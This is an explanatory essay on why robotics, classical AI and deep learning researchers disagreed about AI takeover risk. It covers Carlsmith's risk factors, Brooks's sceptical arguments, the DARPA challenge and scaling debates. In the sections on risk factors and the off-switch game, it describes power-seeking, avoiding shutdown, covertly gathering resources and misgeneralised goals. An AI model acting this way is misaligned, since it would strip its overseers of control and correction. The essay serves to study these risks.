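# Why robotics and machine learning researchers differed on AI takeover risk

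## The disagreement and the three research communities

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about whether and when it could escape human control and displace humanity. Between about 2010 and 2024, their answers ranged from centuries away to possibly within decades. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that a machine able to intend harm would take, "most likely, centuries". Another roboticist, Hans Moravec, predicted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that a $1,000 computer would match the processing power of the human brain by about 2030. Researchers' estimates of the probability vary as widely as their dates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from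 AI at 99 percent, while another computer scientist, Yann LeCun, puts it at effectively zero.

There is little survey evidence that roboticists worry less about AI takeover than deep learning researchers do, and some of the evidence suggests the opposite. A common explanation of the disagreement is nonetheless that roboticists discount the danger because they work for years with machines that break easily, while deep learning researchers take it more seriously because they watch their systems improve every year. Brooks and Moravec don't fit this explanation well, since they disagree even though both made their careers in robotics. Still, people in robotics, classical AI and deep learning work with different machines that go wrong in different ways, and much of the argument is hard to follow without knowing what those failures are.

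### What counts as a takeover

An AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. It does not require one dominant system, since many competing systems could also leave humans without control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), an analysis for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares the human position to that of chimpanzees, which have lost out to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world.

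Existential risk is the wider term, covering human extinction and any similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future, whatever the cause, so a nuclear war could qualify. Most writers assume that a takeover would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith makes this a separate premise, because someone who expected the AI systems to create a good future could reject it.

Policy writers more often use the broader phrase "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to AI that operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it. This includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. Takeover is the active kind. However, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), discussions of loss of control typically concern takeover by systems that are highly capable and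 misaligned, meaning they tend to act against what their designers or users intend.

A person can worry about misuse, job loss and autonomous weapons while dismissing AI takeover. In misuse, a human directs the system towards harm. Job loss can happen even if every system does exactly what its owner wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that AI could affect tasks in around 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies.

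Concern about weapons is the concern most easily confused with fear of AI takeover, because many robotics researchers spoke out about weapons. In July 2015 a group of scientists released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. The copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against such weapons, gives a combined count of 2,981 signatories from AI and robotics, including the roboticists Allison Okamura of Stanford and Carme Torras of Barcelona. Fourteen current and past presidents of AI and robotics societies signed, according to the physicist Tegmark, who helped organise the letter (*Open letter on AI weapons*, 2015). The signatories feared an arms race, followed by cheap weapons in the hands of terrorists and dictators. Every harm they listed would start with people who intended it. Business Insider nonetheless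 presented the letter as one of the latest warnings about existential threats from superintelligent AI. Anyone who read it that way would have counted many roboticists as worried about something they had not mentioned.

### Robotics, classical AI and deep learning

Roboticists build machines that sense and move in the physical world, and they tend to judge them by the tasks they complete on real hardware, often against a clock. In June 2015, the Pentagon's research agency held the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest, in California. Each robot had one hour to score eight points for tasks such as driving a car, opening a door and climbing stairs, according to WGBH's *At DARPA Challenge, Robots Slowly Move Toward Better Disaster Recovery* (2015). The winner needed nearly 45 minutes for a course that, according to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge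 Was A Bust*, a kindergartner could probably finish in ten.

Failure in robotics is physical and usually public. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, some robots grasped thin air or walked into walls, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*. MIT's team forgot to turn off the foot-throttle controller, and its humanoid fell out of the car onto the asphalt and broke its right arm. Hardware also wears out. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues reported that their own humanoid ran for hours or at most days between breakdowns. They also found that all of the top six teams had made major operator errors, so the robots did not cause all of the failures.

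Classical AI uses explicit symbols, logic, search, planning and models of rational agents. Its practitioners write down what a program should know and how it may draw conclusions. STRIPS, a planning program of the 1970s, could work out the order in which to stack a set of blocks. A program succeeds when it finds a plan that reaches the goal, produces a valid proof or wins a game of chess, and a researcher can often check the result line by line. These programs struggle with anything the written description of the world leaves out. The computer scientist Doug Lenat led the best-known attempt to extend that description, a project called Cyc, whose staff encoded common sense by hand as millions of logical sentences. Brooks wrote in Robohub that some twenty years of this work had not given any AI system even a simple understanding of the world. He was not a neutral judge, because he had built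 his reputation in the 1980s on robots that did without such reasoning, but few people in 2014 would have called Cyc a success by its original goals.

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks trained on large amounts of data. Engineers choose the network, the data and the signal that rewards good answers, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour directly. The best-known product is the large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Such a model can converse, write code and act as an agent, which means carrying out a series of steps towards a goal. Researchers in this field compare systems by their scores on shared tests, called benchmarks, often next to a human score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical example in which the top model at the time got 50.1 percent right on a test of reading analog clocks, while people got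 90.1 percent.

A trained network can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate, but it had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended, and they could not have known this from its training scores. The experiment raises the question of what a stronger machine would aim at, whereas a robot lying on its back suggests that machines are weak.

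These fields overlap. Robot learning, which trains robots with machine learning, belongs to both robotics and deep learning. Shakey, a mobile robot that engineers at the Stanford Research Institute began building in the 1960s, combined classical planning with a moving body. Moravec wrote his doctoral thesis on a robot vehicle under John McCarthy, one of the founders of classical AI, but the two disagreed about what AI still needed. McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec had tried to make a computer see in stereo and concluded that the machine was hopelessly slow. He estimated the brain's processing power by scaling up from the retina, eventually arriving at 100 trillion operations per second, and used a chart of falling computing costs to predict when computers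 would reach that level.

That old disagreement explains a good deal about later timelines. Researchers who think the obstacle is computing power can extrapolate its growth and name a decade, but those waiting for a missing idea have no trend to extrapolate, so they can say "centuries" or "nobody knows" with equal justification.

### Moravec's paradox and brittleness

Moravec's paradox, a popular rule of thumb in the field, is that reasoning tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, while perception and movement, which people find easy, are hard for machines. For a robot playing chess against a grandmaster, choosing a move is easier than picking up the piece and setting it down on the right square.

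The chess example comes from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to look like a trade-off. This is a good objection to the strong form of the rule, but Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, states a more modest form, in which a task's difficulty for humans tells you little about its difficulty for AI. Even if only the modest form is true, intuition can mislead in either direction. A roboticist who treats tidying a kitchen as the test of intelligence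 will think capable AI is far off, while somebody who looks at programming or persuasion may expect trouble long before any machine can load a dishwasher.

Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail when conditions differ slightly from those it was built or trained for. The winning team in 2015, from the South Korean institute KAIST, had practised cutting a hole in a wall with a drill. The drill bit at the contest was slightly longer, and Atkeson and colleagues list this among the causes of problems. They add that behaviours that had worked perfectly in their own laboratory became erratic at a DARPA test site with a supposedly identical set-up.

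Many people who watched videos of the falling robots joked that they need not fear their robot overlords just yet. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* warned against drawing much comfort from the clips, because the robots had improved so much since the trials of December 2013, when tethers caught them as they fell. The falls are also evidence only of how capable robots are now, and capability is just one part of an estimate of takeover risk.

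### Splitting a risk estimate into three factors

The estimate becomes easier to argue about as a product of three probabilities:

Risk of takeover by a given date = (chance of sufficiently capable AI by that date) × (chance that it would seek power against human wishes, if it existed) × (chance that it would succeed, if it tried)

The first factor is timing. Surveys usually measure it by asking when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. The exact wording varies, but HLMI means machines that can do most or all human work at least as well as people. It is only a proxy for dangerous AI, since a system might be dangerous without being able to do every job, or might do every job safely.

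The second factor depends on two ideas. One is the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a capable system pursue what its designers intend. The coin experiment is a simplified example of this problem. The other is the argument from instrumental incentives, according to which almost any goal gives a capable system reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources, because it will not reach its goal if it is switched off or lacks computing power. Sceptics reply that future AI may not have goals in the relevant sense.

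The third factor depends on the opposition a power-seeking system would face. The system would need money, computers and perhaps human help, and would have to get them undetected or despite being detected. Carlsmith stresses that a system could do more than a trillion dollars of damage and still fall far short of disempowering humanity.

In a hypothetical example, one researcher gives a 10 percent chance of sufficiently capable AI by 2070, a 30 percent chance that it would seek power, and a 20 percent chance that it would succeed. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent. A colleague accepts the last two figures but raises the first to 60 percent, and gets 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036, or 3.6 percent. The sixfold difference comes entirely from their views on timing. A third researcher agrees with the colleague on timing but gives only a 5 percent chance that the AI would seek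 power, and gets 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6 percent again. The first and third researchers would give the same answer on a survey for different reasons, and a breakthrough in AI capability should alarm the first far more than the third.

Carlsmith's own calculation has six steps, which can be grouped roughly into these three. He gave 65 percent to the necessary systems being feasible by 2070. He then gave 80 percent to the step on incentives to build them, 40 percent to the step on the difficulty of aligning them, and 65 percent to the chance that some would seek power with very costly results. These three multiply to about 21 percent. He put the chance that this would end with humanity disempowered at 40 percent. Multiplying all five figures gives 5.4 percent, close to his published total of about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent. A later literature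 review, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), also regroups his premises under broader headings.

Carlsmith lists several known weaknesses of this kind of multiplication. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have come true, so they tend to set the later probabilities too low. Adding steps pushes the answer down almost automatically. A takeover could also happen by a route that skips one of the steps. The deadline matters too, because "centuries away" makes the first factor tiny for 2070 but leaves the other two unchanged. A person who says it may therefore be postponing the risk rather than denying it. Yampolskiy (2021) is a committed advocate, but he draws a sound distinction in *AI Risk Skepticism*, where for this reason he classes "too far" as an objection about priorities rather than a technical objection such as "we can always just turn it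 off".

People also rarely disagree about only one factor. In Field's survey of 111 experts, opinions clustered around two outlooks, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could switch it off if it misbehaved, which lowers both the second and third factors.

### From 2010 to 2024

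Researchers who lived through the same events drew different lessons from them, partly because they began with different priors. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before weighing a new piece of evidence. The main events were these:

- 2009. Just before the period opens, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, reported overall scepticism about "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems", in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes.
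- 2012. Neural networks running on graphics processors brought a sudden jump in object recognition. As Narayanan notes in AI as Normal Technology, most of the underlying ideas dated from the 1980s, and computer vision soon stopped being a stock example of Moravec's paradox.
- 2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length case for concern. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a remark that Business Insider recalled the following year.
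- 2015. In January scientists and entrepreneurs signed a letter calling for "robust and beneficial" AI research. The DARPA finals followed in June and the weapons letter in July.
- 2017. A conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles for beneficial AI, which thousands of AI researchers later endorsed.
- Late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model. Field notes that the release significantly changed how survey respondents saw progress towards human-level AI.
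- 2023. In May many prominent AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, became the best-known voices for that view.
- 2024. In December, two years after ChatGPT, Erdil was still using Moravec's paradox to work out which kinds of job would be hardest to automate.

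## Roboticists who dismissed takeover, and those who did not

Rodney Brooks made the best-known argument by a roboticist against worrying about AI takeover. He ran MIT's main AI laboratory from 1997 to 2007, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks*, and co-founded iRobot, the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In November 2014, on the website of his next company, Rethink Robotics, he told readers to relax and said malevolent AI was centuries away. Other roboticists said similar things, but some of the earliest and most confident forecasts of machines overtaking people also came from robotics.

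### Brooks's 2014 essay

Brooks began his essay, which Robohub republished, with deep learning, the advance then making headlines. It had made programs good at classifying inputs, so they could recognise a cat in a picture, or a temperature reading that meant part of a jet engine would soon fail. He argued that recognising cats is a long way from knowing what a cat is. The program does not know how a cat differs from a dog, or that cats and dogs resemble each other more than either resembles a salamander. It also cannot explain its answer or work out what would follow if the answer were wrong.

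Brooks also argued that existing machines don't want anything. He thought the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot, since most others repeated a fixed routine or had a human operator. A Roomba comes out on schedule, copes with rearranged furniture and detects stairs before it falls down them. When its acoustic sensor picks up dirt rattling through the suction system, it circles that spot until the rattling dies down. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, whereas even sheep, Brooks pointed out, recognise people as a special category. It doesn't know that humans or houses exist, or that its job is to clean people's houses.

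Baxter, a two-armed factory robot Rethink sold, had slightly more common sense. It stopped a movement if it had dropped the part, and backed off after bumping into somebody. But it had no general concept of a person that covered both someone standing in its way and the person who had trained it.

Brooks then listed what a successfully malevolent AI would need: a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools dexterous enough to outmanoeuvre people, and an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them. He considered each much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, as birds do. People had flown winged machines for over a century before researchers such as Russ Tedrake at MIT managed such a landing. Faster computers helped, but the researchers still had to work out the mathematics of how a wing stalls. The example counts against forecasts like Hans Moravec's, which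 relied on cheaper computing.

Brooks was right about the Roomba and Baxter, and he was in a position to know, but his inference from those robots to "centuries" is weak. In the same essay he cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions of human-level AI. It found that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions and that both favoured dates 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing, and he called the time scale "a completely open question". If so, "centuries" is a guess too, and nobody can rule out decades. The branch landing is also only one example, and progress was much faster in image labelling, which Brooks acknowledged a few months later had gone far beyond what AI practitioners would have predicted five years earlier.

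The essay dealt only with machines that intend evil. It didn't consider a machine that causes a disaster while competently pursuing some ordinary goal. Motherboard largely agreed with Brooks about killer AI, but complained that he had overlooked job losses. It thought it ironic that his own company was selling a robot that could put low-paid people out of work.

### Performance and competence

Brooks's most useful contribution to the debate is his explanation that people overrate machines because they generalise from one performance to a wider competence. If a stranger in a foreign city gives you sensible directions in your own language, you can reasonably expect them to know how to pay for the bus too. This inference usually works with people but fails with machines. Brooks (2017) gave the example of a program that correctly labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person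 who could do that could also tell you the shape of a Frisbee, roughly how far people throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could not answer any of these questions, or say what a person is.

Brooks had made the same argument about chess in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). Chess programs on ordinary laptops outranked every human who had ever played, but they couldn't explain why a move was good, except that it led to positions where the opponent had worse options. They could help a person improve only by playing against them. Similarly, an image labeller that had learned to spot babies might also label a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby. Brooks concluded that fears of AI conquering humanity were "not even remotely well grounded", and compared them to seeing a more efficient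 car engine and expecting warp drive.

This is a strong argument against inferring general intelligence from a single impressive demonstration. It is less useful for judging a system that performs well on thousands of unrelated tasks, since such breadth is most of what people mean by competence. It also depends on the assumption that a machine must be broadly competent before it is dangerous.

Confusing performance with competence is one of seven errors in Brooks's 2017 essay, and several of the others concern speed. He illustrated the danger of extrapolation with the iPod. The storage that $400 would buy doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Had that continued, a 2017 model would have held 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year held 256. Growth stopped once people could carry all their music in one hand. He thought AI had even less of a trend to extrapolate,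 because deep learning was an isolated event and there was no law for predicting when the next one would come.

That last claim has held up poorly, because researchers have since found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and computing power. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) credits these laws with driving significant advances in language and vision. Engineers therefore did have a trend to follow, although the laws don't guarantee that growth will continue, and Brooks's iPod is still a fair warning.

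Another of the seven errors he listed concerned the speed of deployment. New software can reach millions of users in hours, but factories still ran on a type of controller introduced in 1968, and rearranging a factory took consultants and electricians weeks. He therefore dismissed the story of an AI that seizes the world's resources to make paper clips, because people would be "in the loop worrying about physical wiring for decades to come". He also expected plenty of warning. Long before anyone built a superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity, there would be annoying machines and then belligerent ones, and society would adapt along the way. These arguments concern whether a takeover attempt would succeed, and they don't depend on AI being centuries away.

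The 2017 essay also considers a case the earlier one left out, in which a capable machine pursues a goal its makers specified badly. Brooks thought this impossible. He argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal that humans had set would also be clever enough to understand the trouble it was causing them. His opponents can accept that and still worry, because the program could understand that people object without caring, as a con artist does.

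Brooks never said that human-level AI was impossible. He wrote that he would not have gone into the field if he had believed that, although he wondered whether people were clever enough to build it. Most of his argument is therefore about how soon human-level AI might arrive.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, iRobot sent in robots that the US military had used for bomb disposal. They arrived about a week later and sent back data from places people could not enter. Brooks said in Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* that this was possible only because 6,500 of the robots had already served in war zones. The robots at Fukushima could inspect the plant but do little of the repair work that might have limited the accident. DARPA set up its Robotics Challenge to find out whether better robots could do that work.

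The finals took place in June 2015, seven months after Brooks's essay, but they are a good public record of the experience that he and his colleagues drew on. Besides driving, opening a door and climbing stairs, a robot had to get out of the vehicle, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, cross rubble or debris, and complete a surprise task. Human operators supervised from a distance. Once a robot was indoors, the organisers repeatedly interrupted its data link so that the operators couldn't steer every movement.

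Three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks. KAIST's winning robot avoided much of the difficulty of walking by kneeling and rolling on wheels built into its legs. A team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition came second. Carnegie Mellon University's robot, which moved on tracks, came third and was the only one that fell and got up again without help.

These were some of the best robotics laboratories in the world, and they had spent years preparing for a known list of tasks. Their members had good reason to laugh at the idea of a robot army. The Robot Report recounts that Gill Pratt, the DARPA manager in charge of the contest, rebuffed talk of killer robots by saying that people should be more afraid of smartphones and of whoever can access them. His comparison suggests that a machine doesn't need to walk to be a threat. The contest tested bodies, balance and remote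 supervision, so it gave no information about what software might do without a body.

### Winfield and Goldberg

In the Observer in August 2014, Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England who works on robot ethics, made a more careful case than Brooks. He argued that for AI to become a threat, people would have to build AI equal to a human, and the AI would have to understand fully how it worked and use that knowledge to make itself superintelligent. It would then have to start consuming resources, by accident or out of malice, and people would have to fail to unplug it. Winfield judged this outcome improbable but not impossible, and worried that concern about it distracted people from dangers such as climate change.

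Winfield allowed that a machine could be dangerous by accident, so he avoided Brooks's assumption that it must be malevolent. But, as with Carlsmith's calculation, the number of conditions in his argument makes the outcome look unlikely, and some of them may be unnecessary. For instance, an AI might gain power without fully understanding itself if human engineers kept improving it.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, was still dismissive in 2025. *Robots are not ready to steal our jobs* quotes him describing the fear that robots "will run amok and steal our jobs" as centuries old. He was "confident that humans have many good years ahead" and added that most researchers agreed. His description combines the fear of takeover with the fear of job loss. His evidence that robots are still clumsy is a good reason for plumbers and surgeons to feel secure in their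 jobs, but a much weaker reason to rule out AI takeover.

### Moravec, Warwick and Dragan

Moravec worked with machines at least as feeble as those that Brooks described. In 1979 his robot vehicle, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. Brooks, a doctoral student at Stanford in the same period, later built insect-inspired robots that needed very little computation, whereas Moravec put his hopes in faster computers.

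Moravec predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that intelligent machines would succeed humanity as its descendants, and he looked forward to it. In Scientific American in 1999, he predicted that robots would reach roughly the level of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. Brooks wrote in 2014 that with spectacular luck AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, which would be by 2044, four years after Moravec's date for human-level robots.

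So far neither man has been entirely right. In the early 2020s, consumer graphics cards reached roughly the computing speed that Moravec attributed to the brain. That was ahead of his schedule, but robots fell far behind it. Brooks noted in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in July 2026 that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any ordinary American home, with its stairs and clutter. Cheap computing was not enough to produce capable robots, but it helped produce language models, which neither forecast had anticipated.

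Moravec's future doesn't fit the definition of AI takeover well, since he imagined people handing over the world more or less willingly, as parents do to their children. Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, predicted a darker future. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that machines would probably rule over people by about 2050. He reasoned that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that machines would come to dominate humans because machine intelligence isn't limited by the size of a skull. In 2002 surgeons implanted an array of 100 electrodes into a nerve in his arm, and he used the signals to control a robotic hand. He thought that merging with machines might be the best way for people to keep up.

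Warwick's argument moves too quickly from intelligence to domination. A more intelligent machine might be able to rule people without having any tendency to do so, and he needed a separate reason to expect that it would. The best-known robots in his laboratory were small wheeled vehicles that learned not to bump into things, about as capable as a Roomba, so his conclusion didn't come from working with impressive robots.

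Anca Dragan took her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where she studied how a robot arm should move so that a person watching can tell what it is reaching for. As a professor at Berkeley, she worked on the reverse problem of how a robot could work out what the person wants, which is a small-scale version of the alignment problem. In 2016 she co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, a mathematical analysis of when a robot would let someone switch it off. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by allowing this, but one that is unsure what people want has a reason to, because a person's decision to press the switch is evidence of what they want. In 2024 she took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

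Dragan's career shows that work in robotics can lead people towards concern about AI as well as away from it. People who work on walking or grasping mostly see robots fail because they are not capable enough. Those who work on robots that operate around people also see robots get in the way while doing exactly what their objective requires, because the objective left something out. Three individuals can't show how common any of these views was in robotics, but they do show that roboticists had no single view, especially since Moravec and Warwick were about as famous in the 1990s as Brooks was.

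### Brooks after ChatGPT

In March 2023 OpenAI followed ChatGPT with a stronger model, GPT-4. Brooks replied within weeks in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, repeating his advice from that New Year's Day to calm down. He argued that these models "cannot reason", have no model of the world, and only track how words go together in enormous quantities of text. He thought people were once again mistaking performance for competence. For example, when he asked ChatGPT how to fix a problem with a program on his new Macintosh, it gave a fluent, detailed explanation that was completely accurate for the older type of Macintosh but completely wrong for his.

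He thought connecting such a model to a robot would be useless because the model could not link its words to things. He predicted that no viable robotics application would make serious use of these models before 2030.

In the essay, Brooks is unusually open about the possibility that he was wrong. He listed around 30 developments that people had taken as a sign of imminent human-level AI, from early theorem provers to Deep Blue and self-driving cars, and every one had disappointed them. He then asked whether he was merely matching patterns, or had become "a grumpy old guy". The question is reasonable because a person who dismisses every wave of excitement will have an excellent record until the one that matters, and the record can't show in advance which one that will be. The record does justify a low prior, but that prior should rise if the new systems do things that the old ones couldn't.

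Brooks's view of the technology changed slightly. "The large language models are a little surprising. I'll give you that," he said in a 2023 interview quoted in KOAA's *Researcher Rodney Brooks says current AI intelligence is overrated*. Tangermann's *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize* reported from the same interview that he still thought they were good at saying "what an answer should sound like". In 2025 he told Newsweek that it was "astonishing" how well they generated language, and that few people ten years earlier would have believed it possible. He expected them to become a convenient front end for more specialised programs, with people still in charge.

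Brooks's timeline hardly changed. In late 2025 he was planning a book on why humans won't create intelligence artificially for another 300 years, according to a New York Times profile reprinted by the Deccan Herald. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he traced language models back through about sixty years of research and said that reshaping an economy takes decades more. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these cycles, he replied that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology.

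Language models now pass some of his own tests from 2017. He wrote then that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Today's models do so easily, and can answer all the questions about Frisbees. Even in 2023 he was passing on reports from experienced engineers that ChatGPT made them many times more productive. He can reply that these are still performances, and that the models lack a connection to the physical world. But in 2017 he had offered the code example as evidence that AI was far from being able to improve itself, and it no longer supports that claim.

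### Will scale solve robotics?

In a comment on Brooks's 2023 essay, one reader told him that combining language models with large vision models would be the most likely way to get robots to handle objects in general. Many people in robot learning were coming to the same view. In November 2023, more than 900 people in the field met in Atlanta for the Conference on Robot Learning. According to *Will Scaling Solve Robotics?* (2024), an IEEE Spectrum article by the robotics researcher Nishanth Kumar, the main topic of debate was whether training a large neural network on a very large dataset could "solve" robotics, that is, produce a robot that could do a wide variety of tasks in any home or office. The debate was about capability, not takeover, but it shows how much language models had unsettled roboticists' views of what was possible.

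The most common argument in favour was that scale had already worked in vision and language, where large models had made major progress on problems that had seemed intractable three or four years before. People asked why robotics should be different.

*Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) 2023 Note* (Kim, 2023) records several answers from a panel discussion. Jeannette Bohg of Stanford doubted that anyone could collect enough data. Language models learn from trillions of words, whereas robotics had perhaps a million recorded movements, which lacked the necessary diversity. Edward Johns of Imperial College London expected language models to become as good as the best roboticists, but noted that even the best roboticists don't know how to program fine manipulation. Zsolt Kira of Georgia Tech thought planning over long periods would remain hard.

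Sergey Levine of Berkeley gave a reason why robots might learn poorly from text. People use language to tell each other things the listener doesn't already know, so they seldom write down the common knowledge a robot needs, such as how it feels to move an arm. This helps explain why Moravec's paradox persisted after language models arrived.

Levine added that training a model to predict doesn't make it decide rationally. To make robots useful, he proposed using language models inside planning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Brooks had found it reassuring that machines had no aims, but Levine, a leading roboticist, was proposing to train them to pursue some. Such training is now ordinary practice, and Jin (2026) includes reinforcement learning in the standard recipe for language models.

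The debate continued at other conferences, including a workshop in late 2023 where participants argued over the blunter claim in the title of Nair, Thomason and colleagues' *Scaling models and data size is sufficient for deploying robots*. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* then pooled 327 research papers and found patterns consistent with earlier research on scaling. These patterns support the optimists' view of the direction of progress, but they don't show how much data a household robot would need.

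In May 2025 six prominent roboticists debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation" at the field's largest conference, again held in Atlanta. Tedrake, whose branch landing Brooks had cited as proof that progress needs mathematical insight, argued that it would. He had also led MIT's team at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where its humanoid fell out of the car. By the time of the debate, his robots were learning to core and slice apples from demonstrations. With more demonstrations, they began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously had to program by hand, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Daniela Rus, who directs the laboratory that Brooks once ran, took the same side, saying that physics gives clean models of controlled environments but "the moment we step outside, those assumptions collapse".

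Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss institute EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that without them "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Billard thought that adding data without underlying structure would produce brittle machines. The Oxford-style debate format rewards clear positions over balanced ones. Even Tedrake, an advocate of scale, said afterwards that robotics would probably need both data and models, and that solving it might take decades.

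Goldberg, who moderated, quantified the shortage of robot training data in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He compared the data available to robots with the text used to train a large language model, which would take one person around 100,000 years to read. He wanted engineers to close the gap with conventional methods, so that robots would be useful enough to sell and could collect data as they worked. The Robot Report contrasts this with the forecasts of Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who expected humanoid robots to be performing surgery or serving as butlers within a few years.

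According to Jin, the prevailing expectation by May 2026 was that robotics would follow the path of language models, with larger models and more data bringing broader abilities. Reliability is harder to achieve. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* estimates that robots need to succeed 97 to 99.9 percent of the time, or more, to do useful work in most real settings. If a job has ten steps and each succeeds independently 97 percent of the time, the robot finishes the job about 74 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time.

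## Classical AI researchers: badly specified goals or stupid machines

Classical AI researchers see a different kind of failure than roboticists do. A planning program can carry out every step correctly and still produce a result nobody wanted, either because its designers gave it the wrong goal or because somebody used it on a problem its knowledge didn't cover. Researchers in the field disagreed about which is the greater danger.

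Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, drew on the theory of rational choice to argue in *If We Succeed* (2022) that machines built on the field's usual principles would almost inevitably take control, because people would give them incomplete goals. Alan Bundy, who works on automated mathematical reasoning at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that the danger comes from machines too stupid for the jobs people trust them with. He based this on decades of programs that excelled at one task but were useless at any other.

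### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, including the possible loss of human control. AAAI lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell. Some worked on planning and reasoning, but Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso and Peter Stone were known for robotics and Andrew Ng for machine learning. Another member, Oren Etzioni, later polled AAAI Fellows on superintelligence. After months of email and phone calls, 19 of the panel's members met at Asilomar in February 2009.

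The panel was sceptical about loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design more intelligent computers, which design better ones still. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described the sceptics as leading AI researchers and attributed the "radical views" to futurists and science-fiction authors. One of the panel's groups suggested explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm" to the public and turning attention to shorter-term problems. The panel's other concerns included privacy, legal liability and criminals who might use machine learning to build better malware.

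Some panelists were less comfortable and wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion properly and estimate how likely it was. Horvitz and Selman give no vote count, so the size of this minority is unknown. The panel also favoured research on checking how complex systems would behave. Horvitz and Selman add that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing, which must have made an explosion seem remote.

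In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had considered warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. They had changed their view of how fast capabilities were growing, which is only the first of the three factors in a takeover estimate.

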